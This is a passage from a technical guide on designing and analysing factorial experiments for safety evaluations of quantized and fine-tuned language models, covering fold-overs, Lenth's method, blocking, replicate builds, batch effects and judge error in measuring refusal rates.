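The usual way to get such cells is a fold-over, which repeats the design with the signs of one or more factors reversed. Stat-Ease's *Foldover* explains that reversing a single factor removes the aliasing from all interactions that involve it. In the example, the best factor to reverse is the judge. The team gives each of the eight sets of responses to the judge that hasn't scored it, so the models don't have to produce anything new. Judge 1 now records 10% for the 4-bit builds in Swahili, and judge 2 records 30% for the 8-bit builds in Swahili. Across all 16 rates, both bit-widths average 15%, so the false effect is gone. The defining relation shrinks to I = BCS, which means bit-width still shares its column with the interaction between text and size.

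Reversing every factor separates all the main effects from two-factor interactions, which raises a resolution III design to resolution IV. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) gives this separation as the reason for the technique, since two-factor interactions that an analyst ignores can bias the main effects. In the example, the eight new cells alone would give bit-width an effect of −10 points, which averages with the original +10 to zero. But the team would have to make four more builds, and the remaining relation, I = CLSJ, would leave the language-judge interaction aliased with the text-size interaction. The team would know that the two interactions total 20 points, but not which was responsible.

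A second full reversal would give the team the same 16 cells again, because CLSJ has four letters and changing four signs leaves their product unchanged. Stat-Ease warns against using a full fold-over on a resolution IV design for this reason. NIST's *Improving fractional factorial design resolution* recommends partial fold-overs when only particular aliases need breaking.

Sometimes one extra cell is enough to tell whether bit-width or the judge caused a difference. The team could rerun the last row of the table (4-bit, text B, Swahili, large, judge 2), where the rate was 30%, changing only the bit-width to 8-bit. The rate should fall to 20% if 4-bit rounding adds 10 points, and stay at 30% if the judge caused the increase. This comparison uses two cells instead of eight, so its variance is four times as large, and it tests bit-width in only one setting. Because the new cell runs later than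 the original ones, the team should repeat an old cell alongside it in case the software has changed.

### Five training changes in 16 cells

Biswa Sengupta of JPMorgan Chase ran a half-fraction with the same structure. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, wanted to know whether five published improvements to language models still help when a developer combines them. Each is a switch that can be on or off:

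- G adds a gate to the output of attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, and makes other layers narrower to compensate.
- M replaces the usual method of updating the main weights in training with a newer one called Muon.
- S adds extra normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range.
- E adds "experts", small sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token.
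- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory instead.

The models were small, with about 51 million parameters active at a time, and each trained on about 300 million tokens. The outcome was the loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model predicts better. Sengupta trained two models with different random seeds for each of the 16 cells given by I = GMSEH, for 32 runs in total. The table lists the 15 contrasts. In the first five rows, a negative value means the loss was lower on average with the switch on. By the textbook convention, each interaction is half the difference of differences.

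| Effect | Alias | Mean | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
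| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |

Four of the five switches help. The experts also triple the model's total size, which may explain part of their large effect. Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, with small interactions. These are small compared with the effect of the experts, but not compared with every gain. If the last row is the interaction between M and H, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by only 0.024 with it.

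That condition still applies after running both seeds. The two estimates in the last row agree well, so they reflect a real effect, but it could equally be the three-way interaction of G, S and E. Sengupta says that replication cannot separate the two explanations, but that running the complementary half or targeted extra cells can.

One extra run in the paper already bears on this. Sengupta also trained the model with every switch off, a cell outside the chosen half, and found that adding the gate alone lowered the loss by 0.019 at seed 0. If only main effects and two-factor interactions existed, the gate's effect with everything else off would be its main effect minus its four interactions:

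0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007

The measured −0.019 differs from this prediction by about 0.02, roughly four times the standard error estimated from the noise between repeated runs. Either the all-off run was a fluke, or some interactions among three or more switches are real. If they are real, the two-letter labels in the table are less reliable than they appear.

### Estimating noise without repeats

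A half-fraction run once has 16 results and 16 coefficients to fit, so nothing is left over for estimating noise. Lenth's method, which the statistician Russell Lenth published in 1989, estimates it from the effects themselves by assuming that most of them are really zero. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, sets out the steps, which Sengupta's seed 0 results can illustrate:

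1. Ignore the signs and take the median of the 15 contrasts, which is 0.0094. Multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141, a first guess at the standard error. (For normally distributed noise, 1.5 times the median size is close to the standard deviation.)
2. Set aside every contrast larger than 2.5 times that guess, or 0.035. This removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median of the remaining 12, which is 0.0068, and multiply by 1.5 again. The result, 0.0102, is the pseudo-standard error.

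In this design, the standard error of a contrast is half the standard deviation of a single run, so Lenth's method implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. The repeated runs gave 0.0036. Lenth's estimate was almost six times too high because many of the effects it treated as noise were real. Only E, M and H stood out when compared with Lenth's estimate, while S and six of the interactions also stood out when compared with the estimate from the repeated runs.

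The repeated-run figure also has a weakness, because runs with the same seed used identical data and their errors may not be independent. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain it. A safety team that built each cell once and relied on Lenth's method could dismiss a real loss of refusals in the same way, especially if it had chosen factors it already had reason to suspect.

### How often the assumptions hold

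Three regularities justify running a fraction:

- Sparsity: only a few of the possible effects matter.
- Hierarchy: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones.
- Heredity: interactions tend to involve factors that also have main effects.

In a survey, Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey checked them against 113 outcomes from 46 published full factorials in engineering and related sciences. They counted an effect as active if it stood out by Lenth's method.

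| Type of effect | Active | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 170 of 410 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 63 of 569 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 26 of 383 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 4 of 141 | 2.8% |

Heredity was the strongest of the three. A two-factor interaction was active 33% of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, 4.5% when one did and 0.48% when neither did. A three-factor interaction was active 15% of the time when all three factors had active main effects and 1.2% when none did.

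The regularities had many exceptions. Many interactions were larger than the median main effect, and Li calculates that a system with four factors is more likely than not to contain an active interaction. At the same rates, five factors would have on average 1.1 active two-factor interactions and 0.7 active three-factor ones. This is a concern for a half-fraction that pairs each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one, because it cannot separate their effects.

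Heredity can help a team decide which of two effects sharing a column is more likely to be real. Suppose the column that BL shares with CSJ shows a clear effect. If only bit-width and language have main effects, Li's rates are 33% for BL and 1.2% for CSJ, so the effect is probably due to BL. If all five factors have main effects, the rates are 33% and 15%, and attributing the effect to BL is much less safe.

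The GM/SEH contrast in Sengupta's results is harder to interpret. The gate had no main effect but M, S, E and H all did, so the rates are 4.5% for GM and 15% for SEH, which favours SEH. The all-off run favours GM, because replacing GM with SEH would widen the gap between that run's predicted and measured results from 0.02 to 0.03. Deciding between them would require running more cells.

Li's percentages may be too high or too low. Researchers often run a full factorial after a smaller experiment has removed the factors that don't matter, and Li notes that this would inflate the share of active effects. But Lenth's method misses real effects when many are active, as it did with Sengupta's, which would lower the share. The count of active effects can also depend on the scale used for the outcome. In a seven-factor study of clutches, taking the logarithm of the outcome raised the number of active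 two-factor interactions from 9 to 12.

None of the 46 experiments involved language models, and heredity may not hold in safety tests. Models differ in which language they are least safe in, so language could have almost no main effect and still interact strongly with the choice of model.

### Screening, extra levels and forbidden cells

When a team has a dozen factors to test and expects only a few to matter, it can start with a screening experiment, which looks only for main effects. Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published the best-known screening designs in 1946. Their 12-cell design handles up to 11 factors. It partially aliases each two-factor interaction with the main effect of every factor outside that interaction. The 20-point interaction between language and judge would therefore shift the estimates for bit-width and every other uninvolved factor by about 3 points, up or down.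 These shifts are less harmful than a false effect of 10 points, but harder to trace.

Adaptive screening uses each result to choose the next cell. Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, trained a neural network to make these choices and tested it on simulated experiments. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it found the factors that mattered without false alarms. With 15 factors and only 4 runs, the network scored 0.16 and the best fixed design 0.03, though a simpler adaptive method scored 0.29. With 16 runs, the network and the fixed design scored about the same, 0.78 and 0.80. This fits their theory, which predicts that adapting helps only when there are fewer runs than effects to screen. Five factors have 15 main effects and two-factor interactions in total, so a team that can run the 16-cell half-fraction has little to gain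 from adapting.

Some factors, such as bit-width, may need three or more levels while others need only two. Connor and Young (1959) catalogued fractions for such mixtures in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments with Factors at Two and Three Levels*. A simpler option is to run the same eight-cell fraction of the other four factors, with I = CLSJ, at each of three bit-widths. This takes 24 cells instead of 48, and the interactions between bit-width and each other factor are not confounded with any other two-factor interaction.

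Standard fractions also assume that every cell can be run. If a quantizer doesn't support one of the models, or a combination always collapses, dropping those cells upsets the balance that keeps the columns separate. A computer can search for a design among the remaining cells. The search typically starts with an arbitrary set of allowed cells, changes one setting at a time and keeps the changes that make the estimates more precise. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) used such a search to choose which prompt components to test on Llama 3.1 8B when every prompt had to contain the same number of components. Computer-generated designs can also need fewer runs. Lejeune Herman and colleagues note that estimating all main effects and two-factor interactions of eight factors takes 64 runs with a standard resolution V fraction and 37 with a computer-generated design.

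Picking a combination at random for each request may be the simplest approach for settings that a team can change every time, such as temperature or the wording of the system prompt. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, proved that switching each factor on with probability one half is close to the best choice for estimating interactions when the team can't use earlier results to choose later combinations. Randomizing every request doesn't suit bit-width or calibration data, because each new combination may need a new build.

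Results that other people have already collected can also lack some combinations. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) suggests treating the existing combinations as a fraction of a larger experiment and working out which effects are aliased. An ordinary regression will usually still produce estimates from such data, but it relies on assumptions about the missing combinations that are easy to overlook.

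### When to run every cell

SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that builds these designs, recommends resolution V if a team can do enough runs and resolution IV otherwise, with follow-up runs for any aliased interactions that turn out to matter. It warns that resolution III designs offer no protection against interactions. Even a half-fraction of a three-factor design is only resolution III, so a team should normally run all eight cells.

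A fraction is also a poor choice if it saves little, such as only a second judge's scoring. Sengupta's 32 runs could have covered all 32 cells once instead of repeating a fraction of them. Each contrast would still have compared 16 runs with 16, so the estimates would have been just as precise, and no effects would have been aliased. The repeats were useful because they exposed the error in Lenth's estimate, but repeating a few cells might have been enough for that.

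Running only a fraction is especially risky for teams looking for rare, dangerous combinations. A harmful effect that appears only when three changes coincide is a three-factor interaction. Running a fraction means assuming such interactions are negligible, and a half-fraction omits half of the cells where the effect could show up. If the team already knows which combination people will use, the experiment needs to include that cell, even if the generator leaves it out.

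A failed build does more damage in a fractional design than in a full one. In a full factorial of 32 cells, the team can lose one cell to a collapsed model and still estimate every main effect and two-factor interaction. In the 16-cell half-fraction, losing one cell leaves 15 rates for 16 coefficients, so the team must assume that another interaction is zero to estimate the rest.

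## Blocking, pairing and replication

If a team ran a cell again with other prompts, on another machine or with a freshly made build, its rate would probably change. Such a change can look like an effect of bit-width or language. Experimenters have three tools for preventing this, which are easy to confuse:

- Pairing puts the same prompts to every build, so that one build can't look worse just because it got harder prompts.
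- Blocking spreads the cells evenly over machines, days or judge versions, so that a difference between two machines doesn't look like the effect of a factor.
- Replication makes the build again from the start, to find out how much the result depends on chance in making it.

### The same prompts for every build

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge put the same 520 harmful requests to eight small models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their percentages imply these counts for one of the models, Gemma-3-1B:

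| | Refused at 4 bits | Not refused at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 16 bits | 409 | 62 |
| Not refused at 16 bits | 30 | 19 |

The refusal rate fell from 90.6% to 84.4%. The label stayed the same on 428 requests and changed on 92, with 62 changing from refusal and 30 changing to refusal. McNemar's test uses only the 92 changed labels, because the others give no information about the direction of the change. If rounding made refusal neither more nor less likely, each of the 92 labels would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 62 to 30 would happen in only about one in a thousand experiments.

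With *b* changes in one direction, *c* in the other and *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which is 1.8 points here. If the two builds had received separate sets of 520 prompts, it would have been 2.0 points. Pairing therefore saved about a fifth of the prompts, which is a modest gain, because Gemma's labels changed so often. The gain is larger when two builds mostly agree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models on ordinary accuracy tests. At the typical rate of disagreement, a paired comparison needed about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one.

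Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. A build that newly answers 40 harmful requests and newly refuses 40 others would have the same refusal rate as before. A team should therefore publish both counts as well as the difference.

Two builds may differ in safety even when McNemar's test finds no significant difference, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. About 71% of Singh's comparisons could neither detect a difference nor rule out one of 2 points. Kaya's first 150 prompts were too few to tell whether a 4-point difference between two builds was real, so Kaya reran the comparison on every prompt.

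The same approach works for interactions. The team calculates the difference of differences for each prompt, averages the results and uses their spread to estimate the error from the choice of prompts. If each prompt has several responses or paraphrases, the team should average those first, because responses to the same request are not independent.

### Eight builds on two machines

Bit-width (B), calibration text (C) and model size (S), with two levels each, make eight builds. Suppose the team needs two machines to test them all in time. The machines might differ in hardware or software. NIST's *Randomized block designs* would call such a difference a nuisance factor, something that can affect the result but isn't what the experiment is about.

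Putting all the 8-bit builds on one machine and all the 4-bit builds on the other would confound bit-width with the machine. Maghsoodloo, in a course chapter from Auburn University, describes the same mistake with eight runs split carelessly over two days. It is better to multiply the signs of each build's three factors and use the product to assign the build to a machine.

| Machine 1 (BCS = +1) | Machine 2 (BCS = −1) |
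|---|---|
| 4-bit, text A, small | 8-bit, text A, small |
| 8-bit, text B, small | 4-bit, text B, small |
| 8-bit, text A, large | 4-bit, text A, large |
| 4-bit, text B, large | 8-bit, text B, large |

Each machine now has two builds at every level of every factor. If machine 2 adds 4 points to every rate, it raises the 8-bit average and the 4-bit average by 2 points each, so the difference between them stays the same. The two-factor interactions don't change either.

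The drawback is that the three-factor interaction now shares its column with the difference between the machines. The extra 4 points on four builds would shift the estimate of that interaction by −16 points, so the team can't interpret it. If the interaction matters, the team can make all eight builds again and split the new set by the sign of BC instead. It can then estimate the three-factor interaction from the second set and the interaction between bit-width and text from the first.

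Blocking works this well only if a machine affects every build equally. If machine 2 handles only the 4-bit builds badly, the machine interacts with bit-width. The machine has the same signs as BCS, and multiplying BCS by B leaves CS, so that interaction would look like one between calibration text and size. Running every build on the same machine is safer where possible. Judge versions are easier to handle, because the team can save all the responses and have one version of the judge score them together.

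The random draw of calibration text can also serve as a block. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* used the same four seeds for its general text and for a mixture of that text with exam-style questions. The table shows the average accuracy of 2-bit copies of Mistral-7B made with one of the paper's quantizers.

| Seed | General text | Mixture | Difference (points) |
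|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 44.67% | 45.15% | +0.48 |
| 123 | 44.74% | 44.90% | +0.16 |
| 456 | 42.53% | 42.69% | +0.16 |
| 789 | 44.99% | 45.03% | +0.04 |

With both the general text and the mixture, seed 456 gave a build about 2 points less accurate than the other seeds did. A team that used seed 123 for the general text and seed 456 for the mixture would have concluded that the mixture lowered accuracy by 2 points. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.09 points if the builds are matched by seed, and 0.8 if they are treated as two unrelated groups of four.

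### More prompts or more builds

Suppose builds made with the same recipe differ in their harmful-compliance rates, with a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 20%. A team compares two bit-widths, with *r* builds of each and *n* prompts per build. Ignoring pairing, the standard error of the difference, in points, is

√(2 × (3² + 1,600/*n*) / *r*)

where 1,600/*n* is the variance from testing a limited number of prompts at a 20% rate.

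| Builds per bit-width | Prompts per build | Responses per bit-width | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 4.9 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 4.2 points. Testing four builds on 500 prompts each gives a much smaller error than testing one build on 2,000, for the same number of responses. Pairing wouldn't change this, because it reduces only the error that comes from the prompts.

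Treating 5,000 responses from one build as 5,000 independent tests of its bit-width is a mistake called false replication, or pseudoreplication. A team that did this would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 4.3. If bit-width had no effect, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 72% of the time, or about 32% of the time with 500 prompts. Collecting more prompts makes the mistake worse, because the calculated error shrinks while the differences between builds stay the same.

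One build is enough if the team only wants to know about a particular file that people will download. The result for Gemma-3-1B is good evidence that those two versions differ. A claim about a recipe, such as "4-bit GPTQ with this calibration text", also covers the builds that other people will make with it, so it needs replicates.

A factorial provides some of this replication without repeated builds. The eight builds above include four at each bit-width, so the main effect of bit-width has the 2.5-point error in the last row of the table. But without repeats, the team can't tell how much of the variation among the eight comes from chance and how much from interactions. Remaking even a few of the builds gives a direct estimate of the chance variation. Sengupta's repeated runs showed the error in Lenth's method in this way.

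### What a replicate should redraw

Running the same commands again may produce an identical file. A useful replicate redraws whatever could have come out differently:

- The fine-tuning seed, which sets the order of the training examples and any random starting values.
- The calibration sample, which is the particular set of texts that the quantizer uses from a larger source.
- The sampling seed, which determines the model's random choice of words at temperatures above 0.

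The fine-tuning seed can matter a great deal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of two harmless datasets, with five seeds per combination, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after the same training, depending on the seed. (These tests used a temperature of 0.7, so some of the spread comes from sampling.)

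Every combination was less safe than its original model, and the drop in safety was larger than the variation between seeds, so one seed would have been enough to detect it. Finer comparisons needed more seeds, because the fine-tuned Llama models, for example, were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using one seed could have found the opposite.

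Fraser and colleagues had 150 fine-tuned models from 30 training runs, because they saved the model after each of five passes through the data. The five versions saved from one run share a seed and most of their training, so they don't count as five replicates.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) also found that seeds can shift safety by several points. It trained Qwen3-8B with two seeds under several recipes. The largest gap between the seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points in refusals of harmless ones. A team measuring both would therefore need more replicates for the harmless requests.

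In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this variation. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds, then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. Across the 150 models, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%.

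Using a single model to estimate the average for its data gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Given the shares of variance, this implies that the order of the safety training alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points. The 3 points in the calculation above is therefore plausible for fine-tuned builds, though these models were much smaller than most that people use.

The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of the pretraining run. A team can make new quantized copies of a small model and a large one, but it usually can't afford to pretrain either again, so it is still comparing one pretraining run of each size, however many copies it makes. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections of data using one model from each, the comparison put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models. This is another reason to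 test more than one model family.

Recording the seed doesn't guarantee that a team can recreate a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, data and starting weights. After safety training, the pattern of successful jailbreaks on the new models had a correlation of about 0.84 with the pattern on the original ones. The correlation was 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run. Tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic had apparently grown during training. A team should keep the weights of every build as well as its seed.

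For many quantizers, only the calibration sample can vary. *REAL-Q* (2026) notes that its method and the ones it was compared with always give the same result for a fixed calibration set. Its 4-bit builds of Qwen3-0.6B hardly differed across five random samples of text, with perplexities between 21.57 and 21.68. Plain rounding always gives the same build from the same weights, so its replicates have to start from different weights, such as separately fine-tuned copies.

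Singh found much larger differences with GPTQ. He made 4-bit builds of four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same calibration texts for both quantizers at each of five seeds. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, each model's GPTQ builds varied in accuracy by 1.6 to 6.4 points. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and test, the better quantizer depended on the seed. Neither *REAL-Q* nor Singh measured refusals, so a safety team would have to measure how much refusals vary across its own builds.

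The sampling seed is the easiest to redraw because it doesn't require a new build. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 requests with mixed labels at temperature 0. For at least 9 of them, all five responses were identical, so the judge caused the label changes.

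For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Repeated sampling is therefore more useful at high temperatures. Many of the label changes between runs cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they also add to the changed labels in a McNemar table. If 10% of labels differ between a 16-bit model and its 4-bit build, a team should check how many differ between two runs of the 16-bit model.

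### Between builds and within a build

Changing the bit-width, calibration data or model size requires a new build, but the team can vary language and temperature within one build. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm trials in which a treatment such as irrigation covered a whole plot while different crop varieties grew in parts of it. Here the build is the whole plot, and each language tested on it is a subplot.

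NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* gives an industrial example of plating 16 copper strips. The current and temperature can change for each strip, but the plating solution is hard to change, so four strips go through each batch. This leaves 16 strips for studying current but only four batches for studying the solution's concentration. Factors that change by strip and factors that change by batch therefore need separate error terms, and NIST warns that using a single error term for all factors can lead to invalid conclusions.

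Language effects are easier to estimate than bit-width effects for the same reason. If a 4-bit build happens to be 3 points worse than usual in both English and Swahili, that distorts the comparison between bit-widths but not the one between languages. A build distorts the language comparison when it happens to be unusually bad in only one language.

Suppose there is one 8-bit and one 4-bit build, and the team tests each in both languages. Builds vary by 3 points in a way that affects both languages, as before, and by a further 1 point separately in each language. With a 20% rate in every cell and no pairing, the standard errors are:

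| Effect | 500 prompts per cell | 5,000 prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | 4.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Language | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Bit-width × language | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |

Adding prompts improves the estimates of the language effect and its interaction with bit-width, but barely improves the estimate of the bit-width effect. A team that mainly wants to know whether quantization does more damage in Swahili than in English therefore needs fewer builds than one that wants to know the average damage. It still needs some replicate builds, because it can't estimate either the 3 points or the 1 point from one build at each bit-width.

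A mixed model, which is a regression with separate error terms for builds and for measurements within them, can handle all of this at once. A simpler option is to reduce each replicate to one number. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two ways of labelling training data, using five training seeds. It calculated the difference in refusal rate within each seed, then built its interval from the five differences:

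mean ± 2.776 × standard deviation / √5

The 2.776 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval from five values. On a set of 1,319 prompts, the mean difference was −5.11 points and the standard deviation was 0.34, so the interval extended about 0.4 points either way. The test produced 6,595 responses for each way of labelling, but the calculation correctly uses five replicates.

### The other prompts in the batch

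Software usually runs several prompts together in a batch and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens so that all are the same length. A model's answer to one prompt shouldn't depend on which others are in the batch, but with some kinds of quantization it does.

Abbas and colleagues tested this with LLM.int8(), the 8-bit mode of the bitsandbytes library. They ran six models on 500 questions, each with a correct and an invented answer to choose from, and arranged the questions into batches in four ways. Rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.6% of the 16-bit ones. Depending on the model, the number of 8-bit answers that changed was 57% to 119% of the number changed by quantizing from 16 to 8 bits, and it was above 100% in two models.

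Repeating the same arrangement did not change any answers. A team that checked for randomness by running its test twice would therefore have found none, and could have attributed every changed answer to quantization.

Padding had a similar effect on its own. When the researchers ran the questions one at a time in three of the models, adding padding changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.4% of the 16-bit ones. Padding could therefore create a false interaction between bit-width and language. If Swahili prompts use more tokens than English ones and share batches with them, the English prompts get more padding, which changes answers mainly at 8 bits.

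The effect of rearranging the batches under LLM.int8() disappeared in all six models when the researchers kept the activations at 16 bits. Changing a batch slightly alters the results of the arithmetic even in a 16-bit model, and rounding the activations can turn those differences into different answers. LLM.int8() also uses the whole batch to select which activations to keep at higher precision, which could have caused the effect, but the effect remained in five of the six models when the researchers turned that step off. NF4, the library's 4-bit format, rounds only the weights, and rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its answers.

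Batch composition also affected refusals. The researchers gave SmolLM2-1.7B the 520 harmful requests in batches of eight, first in their original order and then in a shuffled order. Shuffling changed one label at 16 bits and 35 at 8 bits. Of those 35 requests, the model refused 15 only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled one. These changes nearly cancelled, so going from 16 to 8 bits raised the refusal rate by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other. In this case, batch composition mattered much more for claims about particular prompts than for the average refusal rate.

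Abbas and colleagues recommend running one prompt at a time at every precision, or at least keeping the batches and padding the same. Running one prompt at a time closely matches use on a phone or laptop with a single user. On a busy server, the other prompts in a batch come from other people and change constantly, so a team studying that setting should shuffle the batches several times and report how much the results vary.

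## The judge as a factor

Because the judge doesn't affect what the model writes, each judge can score every response. In the running example, scoring the 16 sets of responses with both judges fills all 32 cells without new builds or responses. Doing so would also have prevented the false effect of bit-width in the eight-cell fraction.

The main effect of the judge measures how the judges differ, not how safe the builds are. If judge 2 records 5 points more harm than judge 1 in every cell, every comparison between builds stays the same. The judge's interactions with the other factors do matter, because they mean that the measured effect of a modification depends on the judge. When one of these interactions is large, a team should report the modification's effect under each judge as well as the average.

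### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A judge that makes mistakes can still compare two builds fairly if it makes the same mistakes with both. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, the study in which Abbas and colleagues rearranged batches, expresses this as an equation. A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is π, the measured rate is

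*m* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)

where the first term counts the refusals that the judge catches and the second counts the responses that it mistakes for refusals. Subtracting the 16-bit model's rate from the 4-bit build's gives

*m*₄ − *m*₁₆ = (*s*₁₆ + *c*₁₆ − 1)(π₄ − π₁₆) + (*s*₄ − *s*₁₆)π₄ − (*c*₄ − *c*₁₆)(1 − π₄)

The first term is the true change, scaled by *s* + *c* − 1. For any judge better than chance, that multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a real effect but can't create or reverse one. The other two terms can do either, but they are zero unless the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the two builds.

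Suppose a 16-bit model and its 4-bit build both refuse 60% of requests, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for the 16-bit model but 0.85 for the 4-bit build, perhaps because the 4-bit build words its refusals less conventionally. The measured refusal rate is then 0.95 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 61% for the 16-bit model and 0.85 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 55% for the 4-bit build. The team would measure a 6-point drop in the refusal rate even though the true rates are equal.

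A change in the judge's specificity can hide a real drop in refusals. If the true refusal rate falls from 60% to 50%, and specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.73 because the judge misclassifies broken text as refusals, the measured refusal rate is 61% both before and after.

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every cell, interactions in percentage points shrink by the same multiplier as main effects, so the judge can't create an interaction where none exists. In log-odds, it can. The earlier example had rates of 2%, 4%, 20% and 34%, with almost no interaction in odds. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in every cell would record 6.7%, 8.4%, 22.0% and 33.9%, which raises the interaction ratio from 1.01 to 1.42.

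### Refusals that lose their usual wording

The clearest published interaction between a judge and a modification comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested harmful calibration data.) They compressed the model's working memory of the conversation by discarding 70% of it. Qwen2.5-3B answered 200 harmful requests, each placed after about 2,000 tokens of filler text, once with its full memory and once with the compressed one. Three judges then scored the same replies for refusal:

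| Judge | Full memory | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Language model | 95.0% | 95.5% |

Refusal fell by 17.5 points according to the keyword list and rose by half a point according to the other two judges, so the interaction is 18 points. A person read 56 replies on which the keyword list and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were refusals that didn't use a standard phrase.

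The interaction vanished when the researchers removed the filler or used a different method to choose what to discard. With a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, it grew to 57 points, as keyword refusals fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's figure stayed at 100%. The classifier checks for harmful content, so some of those replies may have been incoherent rather than refusals. On another set of harmful requests, both judges showed a fall of 4.5 points, which suggests that compression did some real damage there. A judge that has passed a check on one model and one set of prompts may therefore still fail on others.

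### Asking people where the judges disagree

People can't label every response in a large experiment, and reading only the disagreements, as in that study, misses responses that both judges got wrong. Two-phase labelling deals with both problems. The automated judges first label every response, and their labels sort the responses into groups. People then label a sample from every group, taking more from the groups where the judges disagree. To estimate the overall refusal rate, the team multiplies the rate that people found in each group by that group's share of all responses and adds up the results.

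In this invented example, each build has 1,000 responses and people label 200 of them:

| Labelled a refusal by | 16-bit responses | True refusals in sample | 4-bit responses | True refusals in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 560 | 49 of 50 | 480 | 49 of 50 |
| Judge 2 only | 100 | 60 of 100 | 180 | 80 of 100 |
| Neither judge | 340 | 1 of 50 | 340 | 1 of 50 |

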